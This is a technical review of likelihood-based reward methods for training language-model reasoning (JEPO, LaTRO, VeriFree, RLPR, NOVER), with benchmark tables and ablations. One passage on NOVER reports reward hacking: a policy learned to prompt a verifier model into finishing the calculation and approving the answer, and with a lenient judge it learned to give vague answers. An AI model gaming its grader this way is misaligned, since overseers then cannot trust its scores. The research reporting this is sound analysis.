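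where π₀ is the starting model. The first part is JEPO's single-sample bound. The second is a penalty for writing traces that the starting model would have found unlikely, and it arises because LaTRO bounds a different quantity: the log-probability of the reference after traces from the starting model. JEPO's bound concerns traces from the current policy. Both methods sample their training traces from the current policy, and Tang and colleagues prove that adding this penalty to their single-sample bound gives a bound on LaTRO's quantity. In the experiments, both teams used a weaker penalty than the derivation calls for. Its coefficient was 0.05 or 0.25 in LaTRO and usually 0.001 in JEPO, where the derivation has 1.

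Chen and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, with 16 traces per problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved when it always chose the most probable token.

| Model | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

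LaTRO's lead is notable because the supervised models learned from the dataset's worked solutions, which LaTRO never used. Chen and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which somewhat inflates the figures for all the trained models. They also tested LaTRO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, and trained the models to write out the option's text. There, LaTRO improved on the starting models by only about one point on average. They suspect that the models could already answer these questions well. They did not compare LaTRO with verifier-based training, so it is unclear how much of the gain on GSM8K a correctness check would have produced.

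### JEPO on checkable and uncheckable answers

Tang and colleagues made that comparison on MATH, a dataset of competition problems with short answers. They used supervised fine-tuning on 7,500 problems to prepare Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then trained them with each method on the same problems and tested them on 2,500 others. The other method was reinforcement learning with a reward from Sympy, a symbolic algebra program that can recognise equivalent expressions. Each method sampled four outputs per problem. Sympy also graded the test, so the other method was trained directly on the measure used to compare the two.

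On the training problems, the 8B model did best with the Sympy reward, followed by multi-sample JEPO and then single-sample JEPO. On the test problems, multi-sample JEPO did about as well as the Sympy reward. Tang and colleagues suspect that training on the Sympy reward overfits the training problems more. The 70B model reached about 70% on the test with JEPO, modestly ahead of the Sympy-trained model, but it also drifted further from the starting model. In line with the theory, multi-sample JEPO reached higher training accuracy for the same amount of drift as the group size grew from one trace to two, four and eight. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward when the model always chose its most probable token.

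The second experiment used only the 70B model and about 22,000 problems from Numina, a larger mathematics collection. Sympy could not check at least 40% of the answers. One reference answer is that x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for all real x, and a program would need special rules to recognise the same claim in another form. Tang and colleagues therefore graded the test twice, once with Sympy alone and once with a language model also judging every answer that Sympy had rejected. The model voted five times on each of those answers, and the majority vote determined the grade.

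With Sympy as the only grader, the Sympy-trained model improved slightly faster. With the judge included, JEPO improved faster and finished slightly higher, especially on the answers that Sympy could not check. A combination that used the Sympy reward when at least one of the four outputs passed, and JEPO otherwise, did well on both measures. However, JEPO's lead depends on the judge, and language-model judges accept a fair number of wrong answers. JEPO trains the policy towards the reference's wording, so its wrong answers might also look more like the reference, making the judge more likely to accept them.

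The two methods also led to different policies. JEPO made the reference answers in the test set more probable, while training with Sympy did not, even though accuracy rose. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable answers. The Sympy reward increases the total probability of all the expressions that Sympy accepts, which need not make the dataset's expression more probable.

In the third experiment, Tang and colleagues used 58,088 proofs from Numina, none of them checkable and many of them several paragraphs long. They compared JEPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same proofs by measuring the negative log-likelihood of unseen proofs, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability. JEPO did better at both model sizes, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. The estimate used for JEPO can only understate the probability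 it assigns to the proofs, so its true lead may be larger. However, JEPO needs more computation per pass because it generates four traces for every proof. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, whose training on similar data was much shorter, only matched supervised fine-tuning.

A more important limitation is that Tang and colleagues graded no proofs. They chose not to sample any because even the best models of the time judged long proofs unreliably. A model that learns to assign a higher probability to human proofs may still make errors in its own.

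### Writing "6" after concluding "7"

Zhou and colleagues object to the unweighted reference-answer term in JEPO and LaTRO. In their example, a reasoning trace about subtracting apples ends with 7, but the reference answer is 6. The term still trains the policy to write "6" after that trace. They suggest this could promote poor reasoning by separating the answer from the steps that lead to it.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because an unweighted term raises the answer's score most where the trace is worst. Suppose the answer is a single token with probability p. The term raises the network's raw score for that token, from which the probability is calculated, in proportion to 1 − p. If "6" has a probability of 0.02 after the flawed trace and 0.9 after a sound one, the increases are proportional to 0.98 and 0.10. VeriFree multiplies these increases by p, which reduces them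 to about 0.02 and 0.09.

A second problem is that once the policy has learned to write "6" after concluding "7", the flawed trace earns a higher reward, so the reward separates it less clearly from a sound trace. The reasoning term counteracts this by making the flawed trace rarer, and the logarithm gives such a trace a strongly negative advantage. Which effect is larger depends on the strength of the two terms.

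Tang and colleagues' experiments with that strength partly support the objection. On MATH, the best coefficients for the reference-answer term were between 0 and 0.01. They suspect that a stronger term encourages the policy to memorise the reference whatever the trace contains, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues describe. On proofs, however, the 70B model learned much more slowly with a coefficient of 0.01 than with a large one, and without the term it levelled off at a worse likelihood. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that a trace for a proof tends to be an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof itself. An outline also rarely states a final result that the reference could contradict.

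The objection applies less to multi-sample JEPO than to the single-sample formula that Zhou and colleagues criticise. If another trace in the group concludes "6", that trace receives most of the weight in the reference-answer term. But when every trace concludes "7", as will often happen on hard questions, the term still applies at full strength to flawed reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also state that JEPO and LaTRO consistently do worse than verifier-based training. That fits JEPO's results on the MATH training problems, but on the test problems its multi-sample version matched verifier-based training at 8B and did slightly better at 70B. LaTRO's gains on GSM8K also show that accuracy can improve greatly with an unweighted term. Zhou and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and the three ablations they ran on their smallest model did not change the term's weight.

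A direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in this weight and count how often each one's answers contradict its reasoning traces. Accuracy alone can't settle the question, because a model that concludes "7" in its trace and then answers "6" is still scored as correct when the reference answer is 6.

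## Does averaging over the reference's tokens give a better reward than multiplying them?

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the reference's tokens and JEPO adds their logarithms, so in both methods a single improbable token can dominate the reward. RLPR, by Yu and colleagues, averages the probabilities instead. It did much better with the average than with the product, but how much better seems to depend on the length of the references and on the rest of the training method.

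### What the average gains and loses

Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token reference whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another.

| Formula | Trace A (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) | Trace B (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 5.0 |
| Cube root of the product | 0.185 | 0.316 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.537 | 0.550 | 1.02 |

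The policy assigns the first token a low probability after both traces, perhaps because it would have used a synonym. The product still gives trace B five times the reward of trace A, while the average gives them nearly equal rewards. Taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, corrects for length but leaves much of this sensitivity to low-probability tokens.

When the reward is the average probability of the reference's n tokens, one token can change it by at most 1/n. If the probability of one token in a twenty-token reference falls from 0.8 to 0.01, the product shrinks by a factor of 80, but the average drops by only 0.04. Long references also give a usable reward, since sixty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each average 0.8. Yu and colleagues could therefore do without VeriFree's seven-token limit.

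However, the averaged reward no longer equals the chance of producing the reference. Take the reference "cepheid variable stars" and suppose that each word is one token. A sound trace that mentions "Cepheid variables" might give the three words probabilities of 0.6 each. A trace that concludes it is a different kind of star might give "cepheid" only 0.02, but give "variable" and "stars" 0.95 each once the training program has put "cepheid" in place. The sound trace leads to the reference twelve times as often (0.216 compared with 0.018), yet the wrong trace gets the higher average, 0.64 compared with 0.60.

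Such reversals require the probabilities of several tokens to vary between traces. If only one token's probability varies, the product and the average both increase linearly with it, and GRPO removes the difference in scale when it divides by the standard deviation. Only one token varies in Yu and colleagues' example, so GRPO would turn the two sets of rewards into the same advantages, even though the rewards look very different.

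RLPR also has no reference-answer term. Its update multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the whole output, including the policy's own answer, which isn't used to compute the reward. Since the reward depends only on the trace, the gradient from that answer averages to zero and adds only noise. The policy is therefore not trained directly to write the reference and has to improve its answers through better traces.

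### Subtracting the score without a trace

Some references are easy to guess from the question alone, so a high reward need not mean that the trace helped. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues compute the average probability of the reference directly after the question, with no trace, and call it r′. The reward for a trace with average probability r is then

r̂ = clip(r − r′, 0, 1)

where the clipping sets negative values to 0. A trace earns something only if it makes the reference more probable than no reasoning at all.

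Under GRPO, subtracting r′ can affect the advantages only through the clipping. All traces for a question share the same r′, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway, so without clipping r′ cancels out. *NOVER* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) leaves out a similar subtraction for this reason. The next table shows the effect of clipping for four invented traces with r′ = 0.5.

| Average probability after the trace | GRPO advantage without the correction | Reward after subtraction and clipping | GRPO advantage with the correction |
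|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +1.18 | 0.20 | +1.68 |
| 0.55 | +0.51 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.40 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.76 |
| 0.10 | −1.52 | 0 | −0.76 |

Clipping concentrates the credit on the best trace and gives slightly harmful traces the same reward as very harmful ones. The trace at 0.55 was better than no reasoning, but training now makes it less likely. If no trace beats r′, all rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

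### Dropping questions with little spread

Training with a verifier often skips questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, because their advantages are all zero. A continuous reward doesn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones, so Yu and colleagues filter questions by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. They drop a question if its standard deviation is less than half the running average over training. The threshold has to move because the typical standard deviation changes as the policy learns.

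The filter matters under GRPO because without it, GRPO would separate eight traces with rewards between 0.801 and 0.803 as strongly as eight traces with rewards between 0.1 and 0.9. Differences as small as those in the first group are probably noise.

Yu and colleagues interpret a low spread as a sign that a question is too easy or too hard. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found that trace length is another cause. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the rewards of traces with right and wrong answers moved closer together as the traces grew longer, and the spread within groups shrank. They also point out that RLPR generates eight full outputs before it discards a question.

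Their alternative, RLCPR, screens questions before the policy writes any traces. It appends "In short, the answer is" to each question and measures how uncertain the policy is over the next three tokens. It is more likely to drop a question when the policy is more uncertain. When the traces in a group are all long and their rewards are nearly equal, it also penalises the longer ones. With Qwen3-4B-Base, RLCPR averaged 58.0% on seven benchmarks and RLPR averaged 56.2%. After 320 steps, RLCPR had generated 0.75 billion tokens and RLPR 1.99 billion. But RLCPR scored 2.7 points lower than RLPR on GPQA-Diamond, possibly because it favours easier questions and shorter traces.

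### Which parts of RLPR matter

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one part of RLPR removed at a time. They tested the resulting models on Minerva Math and on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems that require known theorems.

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtraction and clipping | 52.7 | 54.1 |
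| Without the spread filter | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Product instead of average | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Replacing the average with the product lowered scores by about 22 points on each test and left the model worse than before training. Multiplication alone can't explain so large a drop, because VeriFree also multiplies, and the same starting model scored 47.6% and 49.0% when Yu and colleagues trained it with VeriFree. Long references can't fully explain the drop either, because performance barely fell when Zhou and colleagues removed VeriFree's length limit.

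A more likely cause is the combination of the product with the rest of RLPR. VeriFree's RLOO keeps tiny products small, whereas GRPO scales them up. Under GRPO, if one of eight traces has a product a hundred times larger than the others, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the rest get about −0.4, even if the whole difference comes from one word. The spread filter should remove the most extreme cases, so this may not be the full explanation either. The missing reference-answer term could also contribute.

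It is also slightly unclear whether the rival reward Yu and colleagues tested took the nth root of the product. Their formula includes the root, but their discussion of the ablation mentions a tenfold change in reward when one token's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, which happens only without the root.

### Results on seven benchmarks

Yu and colleagues removed mathematics, history and school-level questions from the collection by Ma and colleagues, then had GPT-4.1-mini select the remaining questions that required more reasoning. This left 77,000 questions for training. Each round of sampling covered 768 questions and was followed by four updates.

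The table compares models based on Qwen2.5-7B. WebInstruct here means 638 questions held out from the same collection as the training data.

| Test | Starting model | VeriFree, rerun | General-Reasoner | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 45.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.4 | 36.7 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 37.6 |
| TheoremQA | 41.4 | 47.6 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 55.4 |
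| WebInstruct | 60.4 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| Minerva Math | 37.6 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 16.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

The comparison with the rule-based reward is the most controlled, because Yu and colleagues trained both models on the same questions with nearly the same settings. RLPR leads by one point on average, and TheoremQA alone accounts for over 40% of that lead. With one training run per method and only 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro, a lead this small could easily change in a second run. Still, the model trained without a checking program did about as well as the one trained with it.

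On Gemma-2-2B, RLPR averaged 26.0% and the rule-based reward 25.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR averaged 42.3% and the rule-based reward 38.5%. This larger gap is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues had to switch off the question filter for the rule-based run, where it would have removed over 90% of the questions.

General-Reasoner, which Ma and colleagues trained with their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, scored slightly below the rule-based model. This looks odd because the rules reject many correct answers. But Ma and colleagues used their own training recipe, so the scores do not show how much of the gap is due to the verifier. For the same reason, RLPR's 1.6-point lead over General-Reasoner does not prove that RLPR's reward is better than a verifier's.

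The choice of questions matters about as much as the reward. Yu and colleagues also trained a model with the rule-based reward on mathematics questions only, and it scored 50.3% on TheoremQA and 50.6% on Minerva Math. Switching to general questions raised these scores by 1.9 and 4.3 points, and then switching to RLPR's reward raised them by another 3.2 and 1.6. Yu and colleagues report that, on general questions, RLPR's reward separated right answers from wrong ones better than either kind of verifier did.

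### How fair was the VeriFree rerun?

Zhou and colleagues had published no results for Qwen2.5-7B, so Yu and colleagues trained VeriFree on it themselves. To make the comparison fair, they used the official code, tried both VeriFree's prompt and their own, and reported the result from VeriFree's, which was better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded every model's answers on most tests, and GPT-4.1 graded them on the harder ones, including TheoremQA and Minerva Math.

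But the two recipes differ in much more than whether they average or multiply. Only VeriFree limits the length of its references. Zhou and colleagues used 16 questions per update on their Qwen3 models, far fewer than RLPR's 768 per round. RLPR also has its spread filter, and Yu and colleagues chose the filter's threshold and the number of updates per round by experiment. Researchers usually tune their own method more thoroughly than the ones they compare it with, so some of the 4.2-point gap may reflect tuning.

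In a smaller experiment that removed the difference in data, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on VeriFree's own questions with three prompts. RLPR did better than VeriFree and its performance hardly depended on the prompt, whereas VeriFree scored 8 points lower at step 400 with its own prompt, which had worked better on the 7B model. VeriFree therefore seems sensitive to details of the set-up, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that moving the boundary between trace and reference by a single bracket made training unstable. This sensitivity is a disadvantage, but it also makes a single rerun weak evidence of what VeriFree can achieve.

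Comparing scores across papers can't show which reward is better. Zhou and colleagues' 8B model did worse on Minerva Math than its starting model, while Yu and colleagues' VeriFree model gained more than 11 points on the same test. The two papers used different models and different graders, and Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method gets different scores under different graders. Kao and colleagues copied their 7B figures for VeriFree and RLPR from Yu and colleagues, so those figures aren't an independent check.

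Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the average and the product in the same training set-up, which used RLOO without RLPR's subtraction or filter. With greedy decoding on MATH, Qwen2.5-3B scored 57.4% when trained with the average and 56.5% when trained with the product. A small difference is to be expected with short references, because the two rewards are identical for a one-token answer and will usually rank the traces in the same order for an answer of a few tokens.

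When the model sampled its answers, however, training on the average reached only 47.3%, compared with 53.3% for the product. Only training on the product directly improves the chance that a sampled answer matches the reference. Yu and colleagues also sampled answers in their tests, but found that the average did better. Sampling therefore can't explain VeriFree's poor results in the rerun, which makes the differences in recipe a more likely explanation.

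### NOVER: ranking traces by perplexity

Liu and colleagues deal with the volatile product in another way. Their method, NOVER, uses the product only to rank the traces in a group and ignores how far apart they are. The ranking is based on the perplexity of the reference after each trace:

P(z) = exp( −log π(y⋆ | x, z) / (|y⋆| · N) ), with N = 1 + log |z|

Here |y⋆| and |z| are the lengths of the reference and the trace in tokens. Without N, the perplexity is 1 divided by the nth root of the product. The two traces in Yu and colleagues' example would have perplexities of 5.4 and 3.2, where lower is better.

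The factor N favours long traces. If a 100-token trace and a 400-token trace give the reference the same probability, the longer one gets the lower perplexity. For the two to tie, the average negative log-probability per token would have to be about 20% lower with the shorter trace. Liu and colleagues introduced N to correct a length bias in perplexity.

For tasks with a definite answer, the trace with the lowest perplexity gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, the rewards fall in equal steps, so four traces would get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Apart from the length factor, the product, its root and its logarithm then all lead to the same rewards, because they rank the traces for a question in the same order. The drawback is that one trace always gets the top reward, so eight nearly identical traces produce the same rewards as eight very different ones. RLPR's filter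 is meant to avoid this.

A second reward counteracts the preference for length. For each trace, it is the share of the other outputs that have both a longer trace and a higher perplexity on the reference, so being shorter raises the reward only if the trace also predicts the reference better. Both rewards are 0 if the output has the wrong format.

Liu and colleagues compute the perplexity with a proxy model, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. Every 100 steps, they move its weights a tenth of the way towards the policy's current weights, so after 1,000 steps the starting weights still make up about 35% of the mixture. This keeps the scores steadier than if the constantly changing policy computed them, while a frozen copy would gradually become less suited to the traces it has to score. The proxy needs little extra memory because training changes only a small add-on to the network,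 about 0.4% of its size. Computing the perplexities takes about 5% of the training time.

Training failed without updates to the proxy and without the efficiency reward. In some runs the outputs became ever longer and garbled, and in others the trace shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's subject. Updating the proxy made both failures much rarer. Liu and colleagues report that training with all parts in place was stable for more than 200,000 steps.

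They trained Qwen2.5 models separately on each of seven tasks, usually with about 2,000 examples. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

| Task | Starting model | Prompted to reason | Supervised fine-tuning | NOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 31.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 | 38.2 |
| General Thoughts | 48.5 | 57.6 | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| WebInstruct | 20.7 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| SS-GEN (story writing) | 24.2 | 33.5 | 37.9 | 50.8 |
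| EmoBench (emotions) | 28.9 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
| ToMBench (others' beliefs) | 44.2 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 67.8 |
| OPUS (translation) | 19.3 | 1.6 | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| Average | 31.1 | 34.6 | 38.9 | 47.3 |

NOVER beat supervised fine-tuning on every task, and its lead was similar with the 3B model, averaging 39.4% to 30.5%. The supervised models learned to answer without a reasoning trace, which puts them at a disadvantage on multi-step questions. Qwen's general-purpose version of the 7B model averaged 46.4% without training on these datasets, so NOVER's scores are less impressive than its gains. A Gemini model graded the open-ended answers.

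On WebInstruct, Liu and colleagues also replaced NOVER's reward with the verifier by Ma and colleagues. The 7B model then reached 30.0%, barely more than the starting model achieved when prompted to reason. The policy had learned to write the first steps and prompt the verifier to finish the calculation, after which the verifier would approve the answer. A likelihood reward can't be exploited this way because it doesn't grade the policy's answer. With Gemini as a lenient judge, the 7B model learned to give vague answers and its score fell to 3.8%.

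Supervised fine-tuning did beat NOVER on FANToM, a set of questions about what characters in a conversation believe. The supervised 7B model scored 29.7% and the NOVER model 23.4%. Some of the questions can't be answered, for example because the character wasn't present when the others discussed the topic. Liu and colleagues explain that NOVER can only reinforce outputs the policy already produces, and the starting model rarely refuses to answer. A reference-answer term, which NOVER lacks, might have helped by training the policy directly on the refusals in the data.

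### Adding the likelihood reward to a verifier

Likelihood rewards can also supplement a good verifier. Yu and colleagues argue that a signal finer than 0 or 1 could help. For example, they consider "199" a better answer than "1" when the reference is "200". The example is not entirely convincing, because their reward measures how probable "200" is after the trace, and a trace that ends in 199 may not make "200" any more probable than one that ends in 1.

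In a test on mathematics questions, adding the advantages from the two rewards raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8% with the rule-based reward alone to 48.8%, but lowered the Minerva Math score from 50.0% to 49.0%. These mixed results don't establish that combining the rewards helps in general.

Adding the advantages can also make the two rewards conflict. Suppose two of four outputs are correct, which gives each of them a rule advantage of +1. The reference's tokens have an average probability of 0.9 after one correct output's trace, 0.1 after the other's, and 0.6 after each of the two wrong outputs' traces. The correct output that scores 0.1, perhaps because it uses a different notation, gets a likelihood advantage of −1.57. Its total is −0.57, so training makes a verified correct answer less probable. Tang and colleagues' combination avoids this conflict because it uses the likelihood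 reward only when none of the outputs passes the check.

*GeneralThinker* compares a 0/1 reward for matching the reference with the log-probability reward, rather than combining the two. It trains Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on the same 21,204 questions, once with each reward. A third version, the full GeneralThinker method, adds a separate advantage for each token of the trace. The figures are average accuracies.

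| Training | Seven mathematics and science tests | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.76 | 31.21 |
| 0/1 reward | 31.48 | 34.56 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| Full GeneralThinker | 33.97 | 37.04 |

The log-probability reward did as well as exact matching in mathematics and science, and did 1.8 points better on the general tests. All four general tests are multiple-choice, so the lead does not come from graders accepting freer wording.

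The token-level part uses the fact that some words in a trace become more likely when the policy is given the answer. For each token, the training program computes the log-probability with the reference in the prompt and subtracts the log-probability under the starting model without the reference. Tokens with a larger difference get slightly more credit. The method limits extreme values and keeps the correction too small to reverse the sign of the trace's advantage. At the best setting, tokens in a trace with an advantage of +1 get advantages between 0.9 and 1.1.

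Without these two limits, the correction lowered the average on the general tests from 36.37% to 34.31%. With both, it added 0.67 points on those tests and 2.48 points in mathematics and science. More than half of the mathematics and science gain comes from AMC23, a competition set on which the model solved four more of the 40 problems. The correction may also reward the wrong tokens, since a token can become more likely because it gives away the answer rather than because it helps to derive it.

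## Why does the reasoning disappear when reference answers are long?

Suppose a reference answer has 200 tokens and the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.8. The whole reference has a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A better reasoning trace that raises every token to 0.81 makes the reference twelve times as probable, but it adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to the probability reward. The log-probability reward rises from −44.6 to −42.1, which is easily enough to learn from. But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on long references with the log-probability reward, the models stopped reasoning before answering.

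The usual adjustments can't fix the probability reward. VeriFree's reference-answer term is weighted by the same tiny probability, so it vanishes along with the reasoning term. GRPO normally scales up small differences in reward, but the constant ε in its denominator is many orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻¹⁹, so they stay negligible. A probability of 0.8 per token is also optimistic. Before training, one of the models in the study had a perplexity of 3.62 on mathematical proofs, or about 0.28 per token. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of around 10⁻¹¹², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

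### Seven ways to train the same models

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models with three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on two datasets with short answers and two with long ones. The short-answer datasets were MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The long-answer datasets, with about 50,000 examples each, were NuminaProof, which contains theorems and proofs, and Alpaca, which contains general instructions and written responses.

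The seven methods were supervised fine-tuning without a reasoning trace, a correctness reward, and five likelihood rewards: the probability, the mean probability, the log-probability, the log-probability divided by the reference's length, and JEPO's multi-sample version. The correctness reward was 100 for an exact match, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. All five likelihood rewards had a reference-answer term, including the mean probability, which has none in RLPR.

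The next table shows Qwen's results on MATH, averaged over two training runs with 32 traces per question. JEPO is missing because it is hard to run efficiently with groups that large. Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always chooses its most probable token, and sampled accuracy is the score when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity of the reference | Trace length (tokens) |
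|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 222 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Correctness reward | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 452 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 | 429 |
| Mean probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 | 420 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 | 381 |
| Log-probability, divided by length | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.6 | 372 |

Greedy accuracy hardly depends on the reward. Using sampling instead of greedy decoding lowers accuracy by half a point for the model trained with the correctness reward, but by more than 12 points for the model trained with the log-probability reward. However, the log-probability model has far better perplexity.

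One model can be less accurate than another yet better at predicting the reference. For example, suppose the policy's trace has narrowed the answer to 12 or 15, and on questions like this the first candidate is right 60% of the time.

| Probability given to the first candidate | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 52% | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 60% | 6.3 |

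The average log-probability is highest when the policy gives the first candidate a probability of 0.60, so training with it produces a policy whose probabilities match its chances of being right. The average probability keeps rising until the policy gives the first candidate a probability of 1. Training with the probability or the correctness reward therefore makes the policy put all its probability on its best guess, which raises its perplexity on the 40% of questions where that guess is wrong. Greedy decoding picks the first candidate in both cases.

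On DeepScaleR, the correctness reward even worsened Qwen's perplexity, from 13.1 to 34.9, while raising greedy accuracy from 14.0% to 38.3%. With groups of 32, every likelihood reward beat the correctness reward in greedy accuracy, except that the two log-probability rewards were slightly behind for Qwen on DeepScaleR, by much less than the runs differed from each other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state this result without the exception.

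Testing with sampled answers may also explain why *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from JEPO's multi-sample version on MATH that does not appear with greedy decoding. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't justified, but in their own runs with groups of four, its sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than the plain log-probability reward's on both models and both short-answer datasets. JEPO averages over traces before taking the logarithm, so a single failed trace lowers its objective less and the policy gains less from hedging.

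Reasoning first makes the reference easier to predict when answers are short. On MATH, where they are, the references have a perplexity of 2.0 after supervised fine-tuning without a trace and 1.6 after log-probability training with one.

### On proofs, the trace shrinks to a few tokens

The results for Llama on NuminaProof look very different. No program can check a proof against the reference, so the table gives only perplexity and trace length. Each question had four traces.

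| Training | Perplexity of the reference | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.62 | 474 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Log-probability, divided by length | 3.06 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |

The lengths include about five formatting tokens, which remain even when there is no reasoning. Log-probability training therefore left about four tokens of reasoning. With so little reasoning, the training is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning, so it is unsurprising that the two methods reach the same perplexity.

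The model trained with the probability reward kept its traces because it learned nothing. The pattern was the same on Qwen, where the probability reward left perplexity on proofs at 3.27, while log-probability training and supervised fine-tuning both lowered it to 2.77. Results on Alpaca were mixed. The probability reward improved Qwen's perplexity from 4.04 to 3.66 but worsened Llama's from 3.85 to 4.84, and it shortened both models' traces. Some Alpaca responses are probably short enough for the product of token probabilities to give a usable reward.

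The logarithm can't be the whole cause of the collapse, since reasoning traces shrank just as much under the mean-probability reward, which doesn't use one. In these runs on proofs, every reward that made the models better at predicting the references also removed their reasoning.

Dividing the log-probability by the reference's length made almost no difference here, but Tang and colleagues found that it spoiled JEPO's training on proofs. Both results make sense. In the plain log-probability reward, the division only changes how much each question counts relative to the others. JEPO takes the logarithm of an average over traces, and dividing before averaging makes good and bad traces contribute almost equally.

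### Why the traces get shorter

Log-probability training shortens the reasoning traces early on. They grow back when the reference answers are short, but with long answers they fall to around ten tokens and stay there.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that the starting models predict the reference better after a short trace. To check, they took 100 questions from a dataset, had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each, and measured how trace length correlated with the reference's log-probability. Across all proof traces, the correlation was slightly positive, but among traces for the same theorem it was clearly negative on average. RLOO compares only traces for the same question, so the negative correlation drives training toward shorter traces.

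The same analysis explains why the probability reward causes no dip on MATH. Among traces for the same MATH problem, length correlated negatively with the reference's log-probability but slightly positively with its probability. If a long trace goes wrong and lowers the reference's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, the log-probability reward falls by 2.3, while the probability reward falls by less than 0.001.

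This accounts for the initial drop but not for the failure to recover. The collapse may partly sustain itself, because when all four traces for a theorem are a few nearly identical tokens, their rewards are nearly identical too, and the reasoning term has almost nothing to compare. On MATH, the answer is hard to predict without reasoning, so a longer trace that works still earns a noticeably higher reward.

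The researchers tried to keep the traces long with a penalty for every token below a threshold l₀:

penalty = r · min(|z| − l₀, 0)

Here |z| is the length of the trace. They set r so that the penalty would roughly cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 training steps, and they tried thresholds of 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens. In separate runs, they penalized drift from the starting model. Both penalties preserved the traces, but stronger penalties made the references less probable. This shows that the policy hadn't found good long traces, though they may still exist, because a length penalty encourages more tokens whether or not they help.

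Another possible explanation was that the models hadn't learned to write a proof after a trace. The untrained model predicted the reference better directly after the question than after a trace. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore had Llama generate traces and trained it to write the reference after them, without training it on the traces themselves. After this warm start, they trained the model with the likelihood rewards. The traces still shrank, but they mostly levelled off at 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning with the same compute, so the warm start had removed much of the harm done by a trace but hadn't made the trace useful.

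One of the two remaining explanations is that a long trace contains many tokens, and a single reward for the whole trace gives little information about which of them helped. The model might then need longer runs than these to learn to write good long traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this would explain the dip and recovery on short answers, but not why the probability reward causes no dip there. They also note that the length penalties should have helped if this explanation were right.

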